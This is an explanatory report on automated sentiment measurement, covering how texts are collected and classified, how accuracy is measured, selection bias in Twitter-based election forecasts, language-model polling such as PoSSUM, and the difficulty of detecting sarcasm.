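# Automated Sentiment Measurement and Its Feedback on Public Debate

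## From posts and articles to a score that drives decisions

Automated sentiment measurement uses software to sort large numbers of texts by tone and report the result as a figure. The texts may be news articles, social media posts, product reviews or comments to a government office. Sentiment here means the positive, negative or neutral tone of a text, and a program that assigns texts to categories like these is called a classifier.

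Companies use sentiment scores to monitor their reputation, investment funds to pick shares, central banks to follow the economy, and political campaigns and public agencies to follow what people write about them. The procedure is much the same in each case. Someone chooses the sources and search terms, software collects the matching texts, a classifier labels each one, and a formula combines the labels into a single score, the sentiment index. When the index crosses a set threshold, someone acts on it. If that action changes what people write next, the process becomes a feedback loop.

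### Choosing and collecting the texts

A monitored channel is any source of text that an organization collects and scores. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional arm of the US central bank, uses only newspaper articles for its *Daily News Sentiment Index*, which excludes broadcasts and social media posts. The economists Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson take the articles from 24 major US newspapers through the news database Factiva. They keep those with at least 200 words that Factiva lists under economics as the topic and the United States as the country.

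A contract document from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, lists what a monitoring company should cover: social media, message boards, chat, blogs, court records and the dark web, with searches by key term and by location. Channel lists go out of date, and the required platforms in this one still include Vine and StumbleUpon, which closed in 2017 and 2018, although the same document mentions X, Twitter's name since 2023.

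Analysts also have to choose search terms. A search for "Shell", meant to find posts about the oil company, also returns posts about seashells and command-line shells, and it misses complaints that mention only "the petrol station on the corner". Analysts can add words to narrow the search, but each added word is likely to remove some relevant posts along with the irrelevant ones.

### Three ways to classify a text

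One headline illustrates how the main kinds of classifier work. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) replaced a key term in real financial sentences with its opposite. In one altered headline, the losses of the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post "Dropped -16%". Smaller losses are good news, so the right label is positive.

A lexicon is a list of words marked positive or negative. The program looks up every word of the text and adds up the marks. If the list marks both "losses" and "dropped" as negative, the headline scores minus two and gets the wrong label. Some lexicons cover general English, such as the one in the popular tool VADER. The Loughran–McDonald dictionary covers finance, where a word such as "liability" is often a neutral accounting term. Companies have since learned to avoid its negative words. Lexicons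 need little computing power, and anyone can check why a text got its score.

Other classifiers learn from a few thousand sentences that people have labelled by hand. Training adjusts the program until its labels match the human ones. FinBERT, the best-known classifier of this type in finance, builds on the language model BERT. Its training examples include the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences labelled by people who know finance. Unlike a simple word count, FinBERT takes word order and context into account. It still labelled the altered headline negative, as it had the original, in which earnings dropped. Cioboata and Bildea suspect that FinBERT associates "dropped" and a minus sign with bad news, regardless of what dropped.

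The same kind of swap left FinBERT's label unchanged in 288 of 317 sentences, or 90.85%. The label stayed positive, for instance, when Neste Oil's "operating profit rose" became "operating cost rose". This was a stress test, so the result does not measure FinBERT's error rate on ordinary news. The sentences all had a named company and a figure, and some came from the Financial PhraseBank, so FinBERT may have carried over labels it had learned for the originals.

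The newest approach is to prompt a large language model, a general-purpose program such as Claude, Llama or Qwen that follows written instructions and needs no special training for the task. An analyst writes, for example, "Classify this headline as positive, neutral or negative for the company", and the model returns one word. For the postal headline, a capable model should return "positive", because it can relate the verb to its noun. Cioboata and Bildea tested their swaps only on FinBERT, so they give no comparable failure rate for large language models. A better-known weakness is that different language models give systematically different scores to the same text, according to research that *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) cites. An organization that switches models may therefore see its index move even when opinions have not changed.

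All of these methods are in use in 2026. The San Francisco Fed was still updating its lexicon-based index in August. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026), a study of shares popular with small investors online, uses VADER as its baseline. Brandwatch, which sells social media monitoring to companies, uses pre-trained models with the same broad design as BERT. Language models are spreading in financial research, partly because small open ones run on an analyst's own computer. The older methods remain in use partly because they are faster. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* gives FinBERT's running time as about 50 milliseconds per document on a graphics card, so processing a million posts one after another would take about fourteen hours.

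### Sentiment and stance

Organizations often want to know a writer's stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against something, rather than the tone of the post. For example, a customer might post, "I am sick of you idiots trashing Acme. Their engineer drove out on Christmas Day to fix my boiler." The tone is angry, but the writer is on Acme's side. A sentiment classifier that marks the post negative is correct about its tone, but Acme's score falls even though the customer was defending the company.

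A text can also sound positive while opposing its target. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone and hostile to Trump. The target may also be absent from the text. In *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), the sentence "Romney will be a terrible president" is negative, yet its author probably favours Barack Obama. A stance classifier therefore needs a target in advance, and it labels the text as in favour of that target, against it, or neither.

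In a product review, tone and position usually coincide because the purpose of a review is to judge the product. Politics is harder because people can express almost any position as support for one thing or opposition to another. A defender of gun rights can praise gun owners or attack gun laws. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) concludes that tone alone fails to capture political direction where rival channels describe the same events. A more accurate sentiment classifier would not help, since it would still measure tone rather than position.

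### How good the labels are

Suppose a company collects 1,000 posts about itself, and careful human readers find that 300 are negative. A classifier marks 310 posts as negative, of which 240 are negative and 70 are not.

| | Marked negative | Not marked negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not negative | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly negative posts that the classifier marks negative: 240 / 300 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of the other posts that it correctly leaves unmarked: 630 / 700 = 0.90. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of marked posts that are right, here 240 / 310, or about 0.77. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

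F1 = 2 × 0.77 × 0.80 / (0.77 + 0.80) ≈ 0.79

The company would report that 31% of the posts are negative, close to the true 30%, but much of that accuracy is luck. The classifier mislabeled 130 posts, and the 70 false alarms almost canceled out the 60 misses. The errors would not balance this way if the true share were different, and any correction needs both sensitivity and specificity.

F1 alone is a poor measure of how accurate the reported percentage is. A classifier that found 270 of the 300 negative posts and wrongly marked 116 others as negative would also have an F1 of 0.79, but the company would report 39% negative. The monitoring company Brand24 nevertheless gives F1 as its main measure of quality.

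Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, ran classifiers of every type on the same 2,264 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. They chose only sentences on which all the human labellers had agreed. Some of their results:

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | F1 on negative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Lexicon | 54.3% | 0.39 |
| VADER | Lexicon | 57.1% | 0.28 |
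| Loughran–McDonald | Finance lexicon | 64.3% | 0.32 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Trained on labelled examples | 91.7% | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 (small version) | Prompted language model | 92.1% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Prompted language model | 93.6% | 0.94 |
| FinBERT | Trained on labelled examples | 97.2% | 0.94 |

About 61% of these sentences are neutral, so a program that labeled every sentence neutral would beat both TextBlob and VADER. FinBERT's 97.2% deserves little weight because it was trained on the collection that the test sentences come from. FinBERT-Tone, a related model without that advantage, shows no statistically significant difference from Qwen. FinBERT also seems to adapt poorly to new data. In *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), further training on one unfamiliar collection cut its accuracy by as much as 30%, and the language models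 in the comparison did better.

Live posts are harder to classify than sentences on which every labeller agreed. Brandwatch estimates its own accuracy at 60 to 75% for most searches, and adds that two people agree on the tone of a tweet only about 80% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those for financial news, but a social media dashboard will probably be less accurate than the benchmark suggests. The usual safeguard is to have people label a few hundred of the organization's own posts, so that the analyst can compare their labels with the machine's.

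### From labels to an index

The simplest index is a share, such as the 31% above. Most indexes in use involve more choices. The San Francisco Fed adjusts for changes in the mix of newspapers, so that adding a gloomier paper isn't mistaken for a worsening economy. It then smooths out daily noise. In its *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19*, an article loses 5% of its weight each day, so about half remains after two weeks. Smoothing makes the index easier to read but slows its response to sudden news.

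Some indexes mix tone with volume. VanEck's Social Sentiment ETF (BUZZ), an exchange-traded fund, tracks an index that ranks companies by "positive insights", which VanEck (2022) defines as a measure of both how positive the sentiment about a company is and how widely people discuss it. A company can therefore climb the ranking because more people talk about it, even if sentiment toward it hasn't improved.

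The meaning of a score can change when the software is updated. *Enhanced text AI models now available on TRAC*, a notice to customers of the monitoring product TRAC, explains that a score of −0.95 used to mean 95% certainty that a post was negative. After an update, the same score meant that the post was very negative. A customer who plotted scores from before and after the update as a single trend would be combining two different measurements.

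### Acting on the index

The BUZZ fund has the clearest published rule. According to ETF Strategy's *VanEck Vectors Social Sentiment ETF (BUZZ US)* (2026), to be eligible a company must typically be worth at least $5 billion and have drawn steady online discussion for several months. Each month, the index provider selects the 75 eligible companies with the highest scores, and the fund buys the shares in the index. VanEck's *BUZZ Investing* (2026) records that the memory maker SanDisk entered the index in July 2026 at the maximum weight of 3%. No manager evaluates each company, and the fund generally would not sell a company's shares because it was in financial trouble unless the index dropped it.

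Brands use alerts more than rankings. Vonage, which sells communications software, describes tools that warn a company when negative sentiment appears around chosen keywords, so that staff can reply before the complaint spreads. Brandwatch says its customers also compare themselves with competitors and look for "advocates or detractors". Both accounts come from sellers, so they are better evidence of the tools' purpose than of their results.

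The documented use of sentiment scores at central banks is monitoring. The San Francisco Fed publishes its sentiment index as one more economic indicator, and its description of the index includes no rule for using it to set interest rates. Political campaigns can use similar scores to decide which messages to repeat or drop, though they seldom publish how they decide.

Security agencies want sentiment data alongside information about individuals. In its document, ICE asks for automatic alerts, for positive, neutral and negative sentiment over a day, a week or a month, and for a count of "negative references to ICE". It lists that count with threats against its leaders, employees and buildings, although criticism is not a threat. If the contractor identified a threat, it would have to report what it could find about the person, including name, address and relatives. The document shows only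 what ICE wanted to buy. The Pentagon Force Protection Agency, which guards the US defence headquarters, also required sentiment charts in software that could help locate people who might pose a threat.

### Where distortion enters

- **Channels and search terms.** People who do not post, or who post somewhere else, have no effect on the score.
- **Classification.** Sarcasm and dialect cause errors, and a correct reading of tone can still give the wrong stance.
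- **Totalling.** Misses and false alarms rarely cancel as neatly as in the 1,000 posts, and a new model or scale can move the index by itself.
- **Fake accounts.** One operator can supply many of the posts. VanEck warns investors that people may post in order to inflate a share.
- **Adaptation.** Writers who know or suspect that a classifier will score them can choose their words to suit it.
- **The response.** A purchase, a public reply or a change of policy can alter the opinion that the next reading picks up.

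## Who is heard and who is missing

A sentiment index covers only the people whose posts reach it. To be counted, a person has to use the monitored channel, write about the subject, choose words that match the search, and post where the platform lets outsiders collect data. People drop out at every step. If those who remain differ from the rest in the opinion being measured, the index is wrong even when the classifier labels every post correctly.

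### From a population to a set of posts

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), an experiment in polling X users during the 2024 US presidential election, puts the share of Americans on X at about 22%. X users have far more education and higher incomes than the general population. Many people with accounts hardly use them. In June 2009, 71% of Germany's 1.8 million Twitter users visited the site only once, according to market research cited in *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010). In that paper's own collection of political tweets, 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the messages.

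Heavy posting does the most damage when one camp does more of it. In the German election campaign of 2013, some Twitter users marked their approval of a party by adding a plus sign to its hashtag. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, counted 24,845 such mentions of the AfD, then a new party critical of the euro. They came from 1,010 users, about 25 each. Angela Merkel's CDU got 3,133 from 714 users, about four each. The CDU won 34% of the vote and the AfD under 5%. (Some very active accounts may also be inauthentic, a separate problem.)

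The choice of search terms also affects whose posts are collected. A search for candidates' names mostly finds people who follow politics closely. Cerina also warns against running a separate search of equal size for each candidate, because minor candidates' supporters would then be heavily overrepresented. A search for names can also miss replies. Tumasjan and colleagues mention an earlier study of political discussion boards in which only 60% of messages named a party.

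A constructed example shows how far this can push a figure. A company with 1,000 customers changes its app. 100 customers dislike the change and 900 do not. Half of the critics post about it, which gives 50 posts, but only 5% of the others do, which gives 45. The company finds that 50 of 95 posts are negative, or 53%, when the true share is 10%. In general:

share of negative posts = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

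Here p is the true share of critics, a is the share of critics who post, and b is the share of everyone else who posts. Only the ratio of a to b affects the index for a given p, and here that ratio is ten to one. With a million customers, the company would have 95,000 posts and the index would still be 53%, so collecting more posts would only make the wrong figure look more reliable. If each critic who posted did so three times and everyone else who posted did so once, the index would be 77%.

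The company cannot calculate the true share from the posts, because it does not know a and b. Its 95 posts, each from a different customer, are consistent with any share from 5% (if only the 50 who complained dislike the change) to 95.5% (if everyone dislikes it except the other 45 who posted). The company can narrow this range by asking people who did not post. A random sample of 400 customers would usually give a figure within three percentage points of the true 10%, provided that nearly all of them answered.

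### What the platform lets outsiders collect

Twitter became the favourite source for this kind of research partly because its posts were easy to get. Gayo-Avello (2013) names its public API, which let programs fetch posts, as one of the main reasons. For the 2010 US elections, researchers could use the "gardenhose", a random sample of between 5.6 and 7.7 million tweets a day.

Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023. By the 2024 campaign, Cerina was paying $100 for every 10,000 posts and could search only the previous seven days. At that price, one day of the old gardenhose sample would have cost between $56,000 and $77,000. X sold larger packages, but Cerina calls them prohibitively expensive. Two free programs that researchers had used to collect tweets were also defunct.

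Apart from its cost, Cerina's package was limited to posts that matched a search and offered no random sample of a day's posts. Without such a sample, outside researchers cannot tell how the posts they have differ from the rest of the platform, which they need to know before they can correct for selection. Checking other people's results is also harder, because most of the tests below date from the years of open access and few researchers could afford to repeat them on the same scale.

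### The German election dispute

The best-known claim that selection might not matter came from Tumasjan and colleagues. They collected 104,003 tweets between 13 August and 19 September 2009, ahead of the German federal election on 27 September. Each tweet named one of the six parties in parliament or a leading politician from one of them. They used a lexicon to study the tone of the tweets, but their forecast ignored tone and took each party's share of the mentions as its share of the vote.

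The forecast's mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between forecast and result, was 1.65 percentage points, close to what the polling institutes achieved. Tumasjan and colleagues knew that Twitter users were not a representative sample of voters, and they were surprised that heavy users had not skewed the totals. They suggested that the large number of participants might make the stream as a whole more representative.

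In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012) replied with their own collection of tweets. For the same six parties and dates, their error was 1.51 points, so the original finding held up on new data. They then added the Pirate Party, a young party with a large online following.

| Party | Share of votes (%) | Share of Twitter mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
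| CDU | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| SPD | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| FDP | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| CSU | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Pirate Party | 2.1 | 34.8 |

The shares are calculated from the votes and mentions for these seven parties only. If the Pirates are included, the average error rises to more than nine points and the Pirates, who took about 2% of the vote, become the forecast winner.

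One could defend leaving out the Pirates on the grounds that nobody expected them to enter parliament. Jungherr and colleagues answer that this expectation probably came from opinion polls, in which case the tweets were not an independent forecast. The original choice was less arbitrary than they suggest, since a forecaster could decide in advance to count only parties already in parliament. But that rule would exclude any newcomer, however strong. And if the tweets match the vote only after the analyst removes the party that Twitter users mention most, the match is poor evidence that Twitter users resemble voters.

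The second objection concerned the dates of the count. Tumasjan and colleagues gave no reason for stopping eight days before the election. When Jungherr and colleagues extended the count to election day, still without the Pirates, the error rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. Counting only from 17 to 19 September raised it to 3.34. The published dates gave the smallest error of the seven periods Jungherr and colleagues tried. An error of 2.13 points is still fairly small, so this objection alone would only have weakened the claim. The two collections also differed for the same weeks. One had 102,666 party mentions, 8% of them for the Greens, while the other had 178,825, with 14% for the Greens. Tumasjan and colleagues had not described their collection method in enough detail for anyone to explain the difference.

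They stood by their conclusions in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012). *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, Gayo-Avello's 2012 survey of the field, reports that they also softened the claim, saying that Twitter data should complement polls, not replace them. However, the 2010 paper had already used the word "complement" alongside its stronger statements.

### Tests against simple baselines

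A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a guess anyone could make without it. In US congressional elections, the easy guess is that the incumbent will win. *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, 2011) applied two published methods to six close Senate races from 2010. The first counted tweets that named each candidate. The second used a lexicon, and credited each candidate with positive tweets about them and negative tweets about their opponent.

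Counting tweets and the lexicon method each picked the winner in three of the six races, no better than tossing a coin. The average error in vote share was 17.1 points for counting and 7.6 for the lexicon method. In Kentucky, the Democrat Jack Conway had under 5% of the tweets but 44% of the vote. The lexicon method's smaller error is little reason for confidence, because its labels for individual tweets matched human labels only 37% of the time, and random guessing among three labels would match about 33%.

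Metaxas and colleagues point out that incumbents won 84.5% of all the races in 2010. That is a harsh comparison for a method tried only on close contests. A fairer one uses the three of their six races that had an incumbent. All three incumbents won, while counting tweets gave the right winner in two of those races and the lexicon in one.

Gayo-Avello had earlier tested similar methods on tweets from the 2008 presidential election, and they predicted that Barack Obama would win every state, including Texas, which he lost. Young people from cities were over-represented in the data, and they favoured Obama. By the time of the 2012 survey, Gayo-Avello had not found a single paper that predicted an election before it happened. Researchers who already know the result can try several combinations of parties, dates and formulas, and are more likely to publish one that fits.

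The survey also includes some better results. One group found that the tone of tweets moved with polls of consumer confidence and presidential approval, though not with polls on the 2008 election. Another group's model, based on facts such as party and incumbency, correctly predicted 81% of races, and adding Twitter data raised this to 88%. So tweets may hold some information about an election, but the evidence for using them alone is much weaker.

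### Attention or support

A biased index might still follow a trend if posting habits stay the same, but they seldom do. In the app example, suppose the critics grow from 100 to 120 customers and post at the same rate as before. The index rises from 53% to 58%, which is the right direction, although the level is wrong and the rise is too large. If a news story instead prompts 80 of the original 100 critics to post, where 50 did before, the index jumps to 64% although nobody has changed their mind.

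In a 2017 study, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether tweets measure support for a party or only attention to it. They bought tweets from the last twelve weeks of the 2013 German campaign and compared several ways of turning them into a forecast for eight parties.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 1.07 |
| Result of the previous election | 3.58 |
| All tweets naming a party | 7.36 |
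| All tweets with a party hashtag | 9.68 |
| Positive tweets, labelled by people | 13.08 |
| Positive tweets, labelled by a statistical program | 14.79 |
| Tweets with a party hashtag and a plus sign | 16.77 |

The previous election's result was a better forecast than any Twitter measure, though its figure leaves out the AfD, which did not exist in 2009. Keeping only positive tweets made the Twitter forecast worse, even though people had read and labelled the 6,479 tweets in that sample. About 62% of the praise went to the AfD and the Pirates, who together won 7% of the vote. Misread tone cannot explain that gap, so the likely cause is who was posting.

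Daily figures suggest that mentions measure attention rather than support. Poll results barely moved during the campaign, while mentions swung widely and showed no systematic link with the polls. Mentions jumped on the day of the televised debate between the leaders. Mentions of the liberal FDP also jumped on 15 September, when the party failed to win seats in the Bavarian state parliament, so an analyst who treated mentions as support would have concluded that the party's support rose that day.

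The tweet counts for the Massachusetts race in the study by Metaxas and colleagues could similarly be mistaken for an accurate forecast. Across the whole collection, the Republican Scott Brown had 53% of the tweets, close to the 52% of the vote he won, but a third of his mentions came in the ten hours after voting ended, when people were discussing his victory. Before election day, his opponent Martha Coakley led with 54% of the tweets.

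Jungherr and colleagues studied one quiet campaign in a country where few people used Twitter, and they do not claim that tweets can never track votes. Where the same parties dominate both online and in elections, attention and support may well rise together. A surge of posts gives a company good reason to investigate, but it is a poor estimate of how many customers are unhappy.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

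Pollsters also have a selection problem. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) cites a fall in response rates to US telephone surveys from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. Pollsters compensate by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which is called reweighting, and analysts can try the same with posts.

Suppose half of the 1,000 app customers are under 40, and 16% of them dislike the change, compared with 4% of the older customers. Overall, 10% of customers dislike it. First assume that age alone determines who posts, with 20% of the younger customers posting and 5% of the older ones. The company collects 100 posts from younger customers, 16 of them negative, and 25 from older customers, one of them negative. The raw share of negative posts is 17 of 125, or 13.6%. Giving each age group half the weight yields (16% + 4%) / 2 = 10%, the true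 figure.

Under the original assumption, critics of any age post ten times as readily as everyone else. The younger customers then write 61 posts, 40 of them negative (66%), and the older ones write 34, 10 of them negative (29%). Weighting the two age groups equally gives a negative share of about 47%, compared with 53% in the raw posts, so reweighting by age removes hardly any of the error.

Reweighting works only when people who post hold the same views, on average, as people in the same group who do not. It cannot account for a group that never posts, because there are no posts to weight. Finer groups help if they capture what drives people to post. In politics, a person's previous vote is especially useful because it is closely tied to the opinion being measured.

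The analyst also needs to know which group each poster belongs to. Unlike survey respondents, most social media users do not state their age and past vote. Jungherr and colleagues list two preconditions, knowledge of the people in the sample and a reasonably stable relationship between the sample and the population, and write that Twitter meets neither.

### PoSSUM

Cerina's PoSSUM uses a language model to infer the missing traits. It first searches X using the names of all the presidential candidates together, and also searches trending topics to reach people who pay less attention to politics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, helps exclude organizations and people outside the United States, and a quota limits how many people of each type enter the sample. The program then fetches up to 20 recent posts from each remaining user, or up to 40 for those found through trending topics. From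 the posts and the profile, GPT-4o infers the user's age, sex, ethnicity, income, vote in 2020 and choice in 2024.

The last step is multilevel regression with post-stratification. A statistical model estimates how each type of person would vote, using data from similar types where the sample has few or no people of that type. Cerina then weights each estimate by the number of people of that type in the population. The result is an estimate of votes, which is closer to stance than to sentiment.

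Cerina ran five such polls during the campaign, so this was a forecast in the sense that Gayo-Avello had asked for. The final one, from 17 to 26 October 2024, covered just over 1,000 users. It gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the right winner in every state except Nevada. PoSSUM therefore beat the obvious baseline of repeating the 2020 result, which would have got six states wrong. However, Joe Biden had won all six by less than three points, and one modest national swing would tip most of them together, so correct predictions in these states should not be counted as separate successes.

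PoSSUM predicted the winners more accurately than the margins. Its typical error in the gap between the two main parties was 7.3 points across the states and about 3 points in the seven swing states, which it failed to rank in the right order. In the states that PoSSUM and each pollster both covered, its typical error was 3.3 points smaller than that of CNN's pollster and 1.1 smaller than YouGov's, but 1.4 larger than Emerson's and 2.2 larger than AtlasIntel's. It performed roughly as well as an average pollster, using a small sample and without asking anyone a question. Its 90% intervals were too narrow and contained only 61% of the results.

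PoSSUM's estimates were badly wrong for some groups. Polls showed Hispanic voters moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while PoSSUM showed a move of 1.1 points. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes and labelled some right-leaning Hispanic users as white. Reweighting cannot fix this kind of error, because the inferred group then depends on the opinion that the weights are meant to correct. PoSSUM also missed most of the shift that polls found among the youngest voters, though pollsters' differing age brackets account for part of the gap. Across all five polls combined, it overestimated two minor candidates, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West, by at least 3 points.

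Monitoring opinion from week to week requires a method that follows changes over time, and five polls were too few to show whether PoSSUM does. Its estimates draw on demographics and past votes as well as posts, and Cerina raises the more fundamental doubt that a language model given only a demographic description of each voter might have done just as well. Nobody can rerun the experiment to check, because OpenAI has changed the model and newer models may have the election result in their training data.

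### Asking a model without reading posts

Parikh and colleagues compared language models' predictions of public opinion with five polls. Other researchers had collected the predictions by asking the models, almost daily during the 2024 campaign, what percentage of voters would view a candidate favourably. This method is easy to confuse with sentiment measurement, but it does not involve classifying posts.

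All nine model versions that gave usable answers for Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability. Their median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave figures above 80%. Errors for Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and whether the estimates were too high or too low depended on the poll used for comparison. Access to web search did not reliably improve accuracy. Many models repeated the same figure for Harris for days at a time, so they are poorly suited to tracking opinion during a campaign. The models dated from 2024 and the questions were deliberately plain, so newer or better-prompted models might do better.

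They bear on Cerina's doubt because GPT-4o appears in both studies. It was far too favourable to Harris when asked directly, but when it labelled individual users and Cerina reweighted the results, the state margins leaned towards her by only 2.6 points on average. The comparison is loose because favourability and votes are different quantities. Still, it suggests that PoSSUM's accuracy did not come from GPT-4o's general impression of the race. It remains unclear how much came from the posts and how much from demographics and the 2020 vote.

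## Sarcasm and irony

A sarcastic post usually praises something its writer dislikes. A classifier that relies on the literal wording marks the post positive, although the writer meant it as criticism. Irony is the broader term and also covers remarks that are not meant literally but do not attack anyone. Research on classifiers often treats sarcasm and irony as one problem.

### Why the words are not enough

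Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, use two scores to detect sarcasm. One rates the literal tone of the words from −1 to 1, and the other estimates how people would normally judge the situation described. A clash between the two, such as a positive tone about an unpleasant situation, is a sign of sarcasm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Commander-GPT*, give the example "Oh great, another meeting that could have been an email." "Great" is positive, but most people dislike pointless meetings.

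A large language model can probably supply that much general knowledge, but it has less information to use when the text leaves out the situation. One Twitter user thanked a writer for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The writer had berated this person at the signing over their claim to be flying to Singapore straight afterwards, but nothing in the tweet reveals that.

The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson pointed out that readers need to recognise sarcasm to work out the speaker's opinion, but often can recognise it only if they already know that opinion. In their account, someone who says "what a great movie" after a bad film is echoing an earlier hope of seeing a good one, so a reader has to know about that hope, or at least about the film. The clue may be in the thread above the post, in the author's earlier posts, in an attached picture (such as an annoyed face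 with a cheerful caption) or in news that everyone has heard.

Some sarcasm does not reverse the tone. "This was not the best movie ever" is an understatement, so a literal reading is negative but not negative enough. People also use mock insults to show affection, and a literal reading of these is too negative.

### Three misread posts

A classifier for Arabic tweets mislabelled one that read, in translation, "Polygamy is very beautiful, but it requires a lot of money." According to *Leveraging pre-trained embeddings in an ensemble machine learning approach*, the error occurred because the tweet used positive wording to criticise and the classifier had no means of detecting sarcasm.

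In a second case, a political post sarcastically called $3.76 billion a "small price". The sarcasm detector in *Enhanced Semantic Representation Learning for Sarcasm Detection* missed the sarcasm, perhaps because it lacked the background information that this is a lot of money.

The third error was in the opposite direction. *When ‘Bad’ is ‘Good’*, a study of tweets about drugs, includes the joke "Marijuana - side effects may include being happy and consumption of fast food." Experts coded the tweet as favourable to marijuana, but the classifier marked it negative. All three programs were much less capable than current language models, which may well interpret the price and the joke correctly. The Edinburgh tweet would still be a problem for any model given only the text.

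### Who decides that a post is sarcastic

For years, the easiest way to label training data for a sarcasm classifier was by hashtag. Researchers collected tweets marked #sarcasm and treated tweets without the tag as sincere. But a tweet like "#sarcasm annoys me!" is about sarcasm without being sarcastic, and most sarcastic people don't add a tag. Those who do may add it because the joke would be unclear without it.

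The usual alternative to relying on hashtags is to ask outside readers whether a tweet is sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, compared the two methods using an older collection of tweets that readers had labelled without seeing the hashtags. Of the 831 tweets originally posted with a sarcasm hashtag, the readers judged 486, or 58%, not to be sarcastic.

Oprea and Magdy then asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, with an explanation of the sarcasm and a sincere rewording. After checks, they had 4,484 tweets, 777 of them sarcastic. None of these carried the usual sarcasm hashtags. Three outside readers labelled each of the 459 tweets set aside for testing, and the majority view became the readers' label.

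| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author intended sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Judged against the tweet authors' own labels, the readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they flagged as sarcastic were sincere, which gives an F1 score of 0.62. The readers also disagreed with each other. Each pair scored between 0.36 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

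The best program tested at the time reached an F1 of only 0.36 on these tweets. The same design had scored 0.87 on a collection labelled by hashtag, so the earlier result was a poor guide to how well it detected ordinary sarcasm. Part of the drop may be because iSarcasm offered far fewer tweets to train on. The authors' labels are not perfect either. Participants chose which tweets to submit, nearly all of them lived in Britain or the United States, and a linguist removed tweets whose explanations were unclear.

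Whether to label sarcasm by the author's intention or by readers' interpretation depends on what the measurement is for. A company that wants to know what its customers think needs to know what the author meant. If it wants to know how a post will affect its reputation, the readers' interpretation matters more, even if they misunderstood the post. The two labels also call for different evidence. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that an author's posting history helped predict intended sarcasm but not what outsiders perceived as sarcasm.

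### How well newer models detect it

*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a 2025 survey by Song, Gao and colleagues, cites a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched humans on sentiment and political stance but had trouble with sarcasm. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even cheap models have since become much better at sarcasm that is clear from the text.

The best evidence of that improvement is *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), which tested 59 low-cost models on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. Half were sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can label 50,000 posts for about $5, recognised the sarcasm in all 500. It was also almost perfect on the other half, which mixed sarcasm with sincere praise, criticism and neutral remarks, so it wasn't labelling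 everything as sarcastic.

Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, found only 4% of the hard sarcasm. On the mixed half, the 59 models found an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93% for every other category. In one post, the writer was "deeply impressed" by a mindfulness exercise that had raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm, and the other 48 classified the post as genuine praise.

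Haman's test was easier than real monitoring in two ways. First, AI models wrote the posts and put the clue to the sarcasm in the text, usually by pairing weak evidence with lavish praise. Second, the test included only posts that three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, independently labelled the same way. Haman checked the labels, but this filter removed the unclear cases on which people are most likely to disagree. A score of 100% therefore means that a model matched all of the stronger models' labels on clear examples.

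Gemini 2.5 Flash had a near-perfect score on invented text but did much worse when it had to combine text with a picture. In *CFMS* (2026), a benchmark with Chinese and English examples, its accuracy was 77% on one language and 72% on the other, while GPT-4o scored 77% and 79%. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the pictures, but success on invented text clearly does not carry over to every kind of sarcasm. Freely available models that handle images were weaker still in *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2025), where accuracy on two collections ranged from 43% to 73%.

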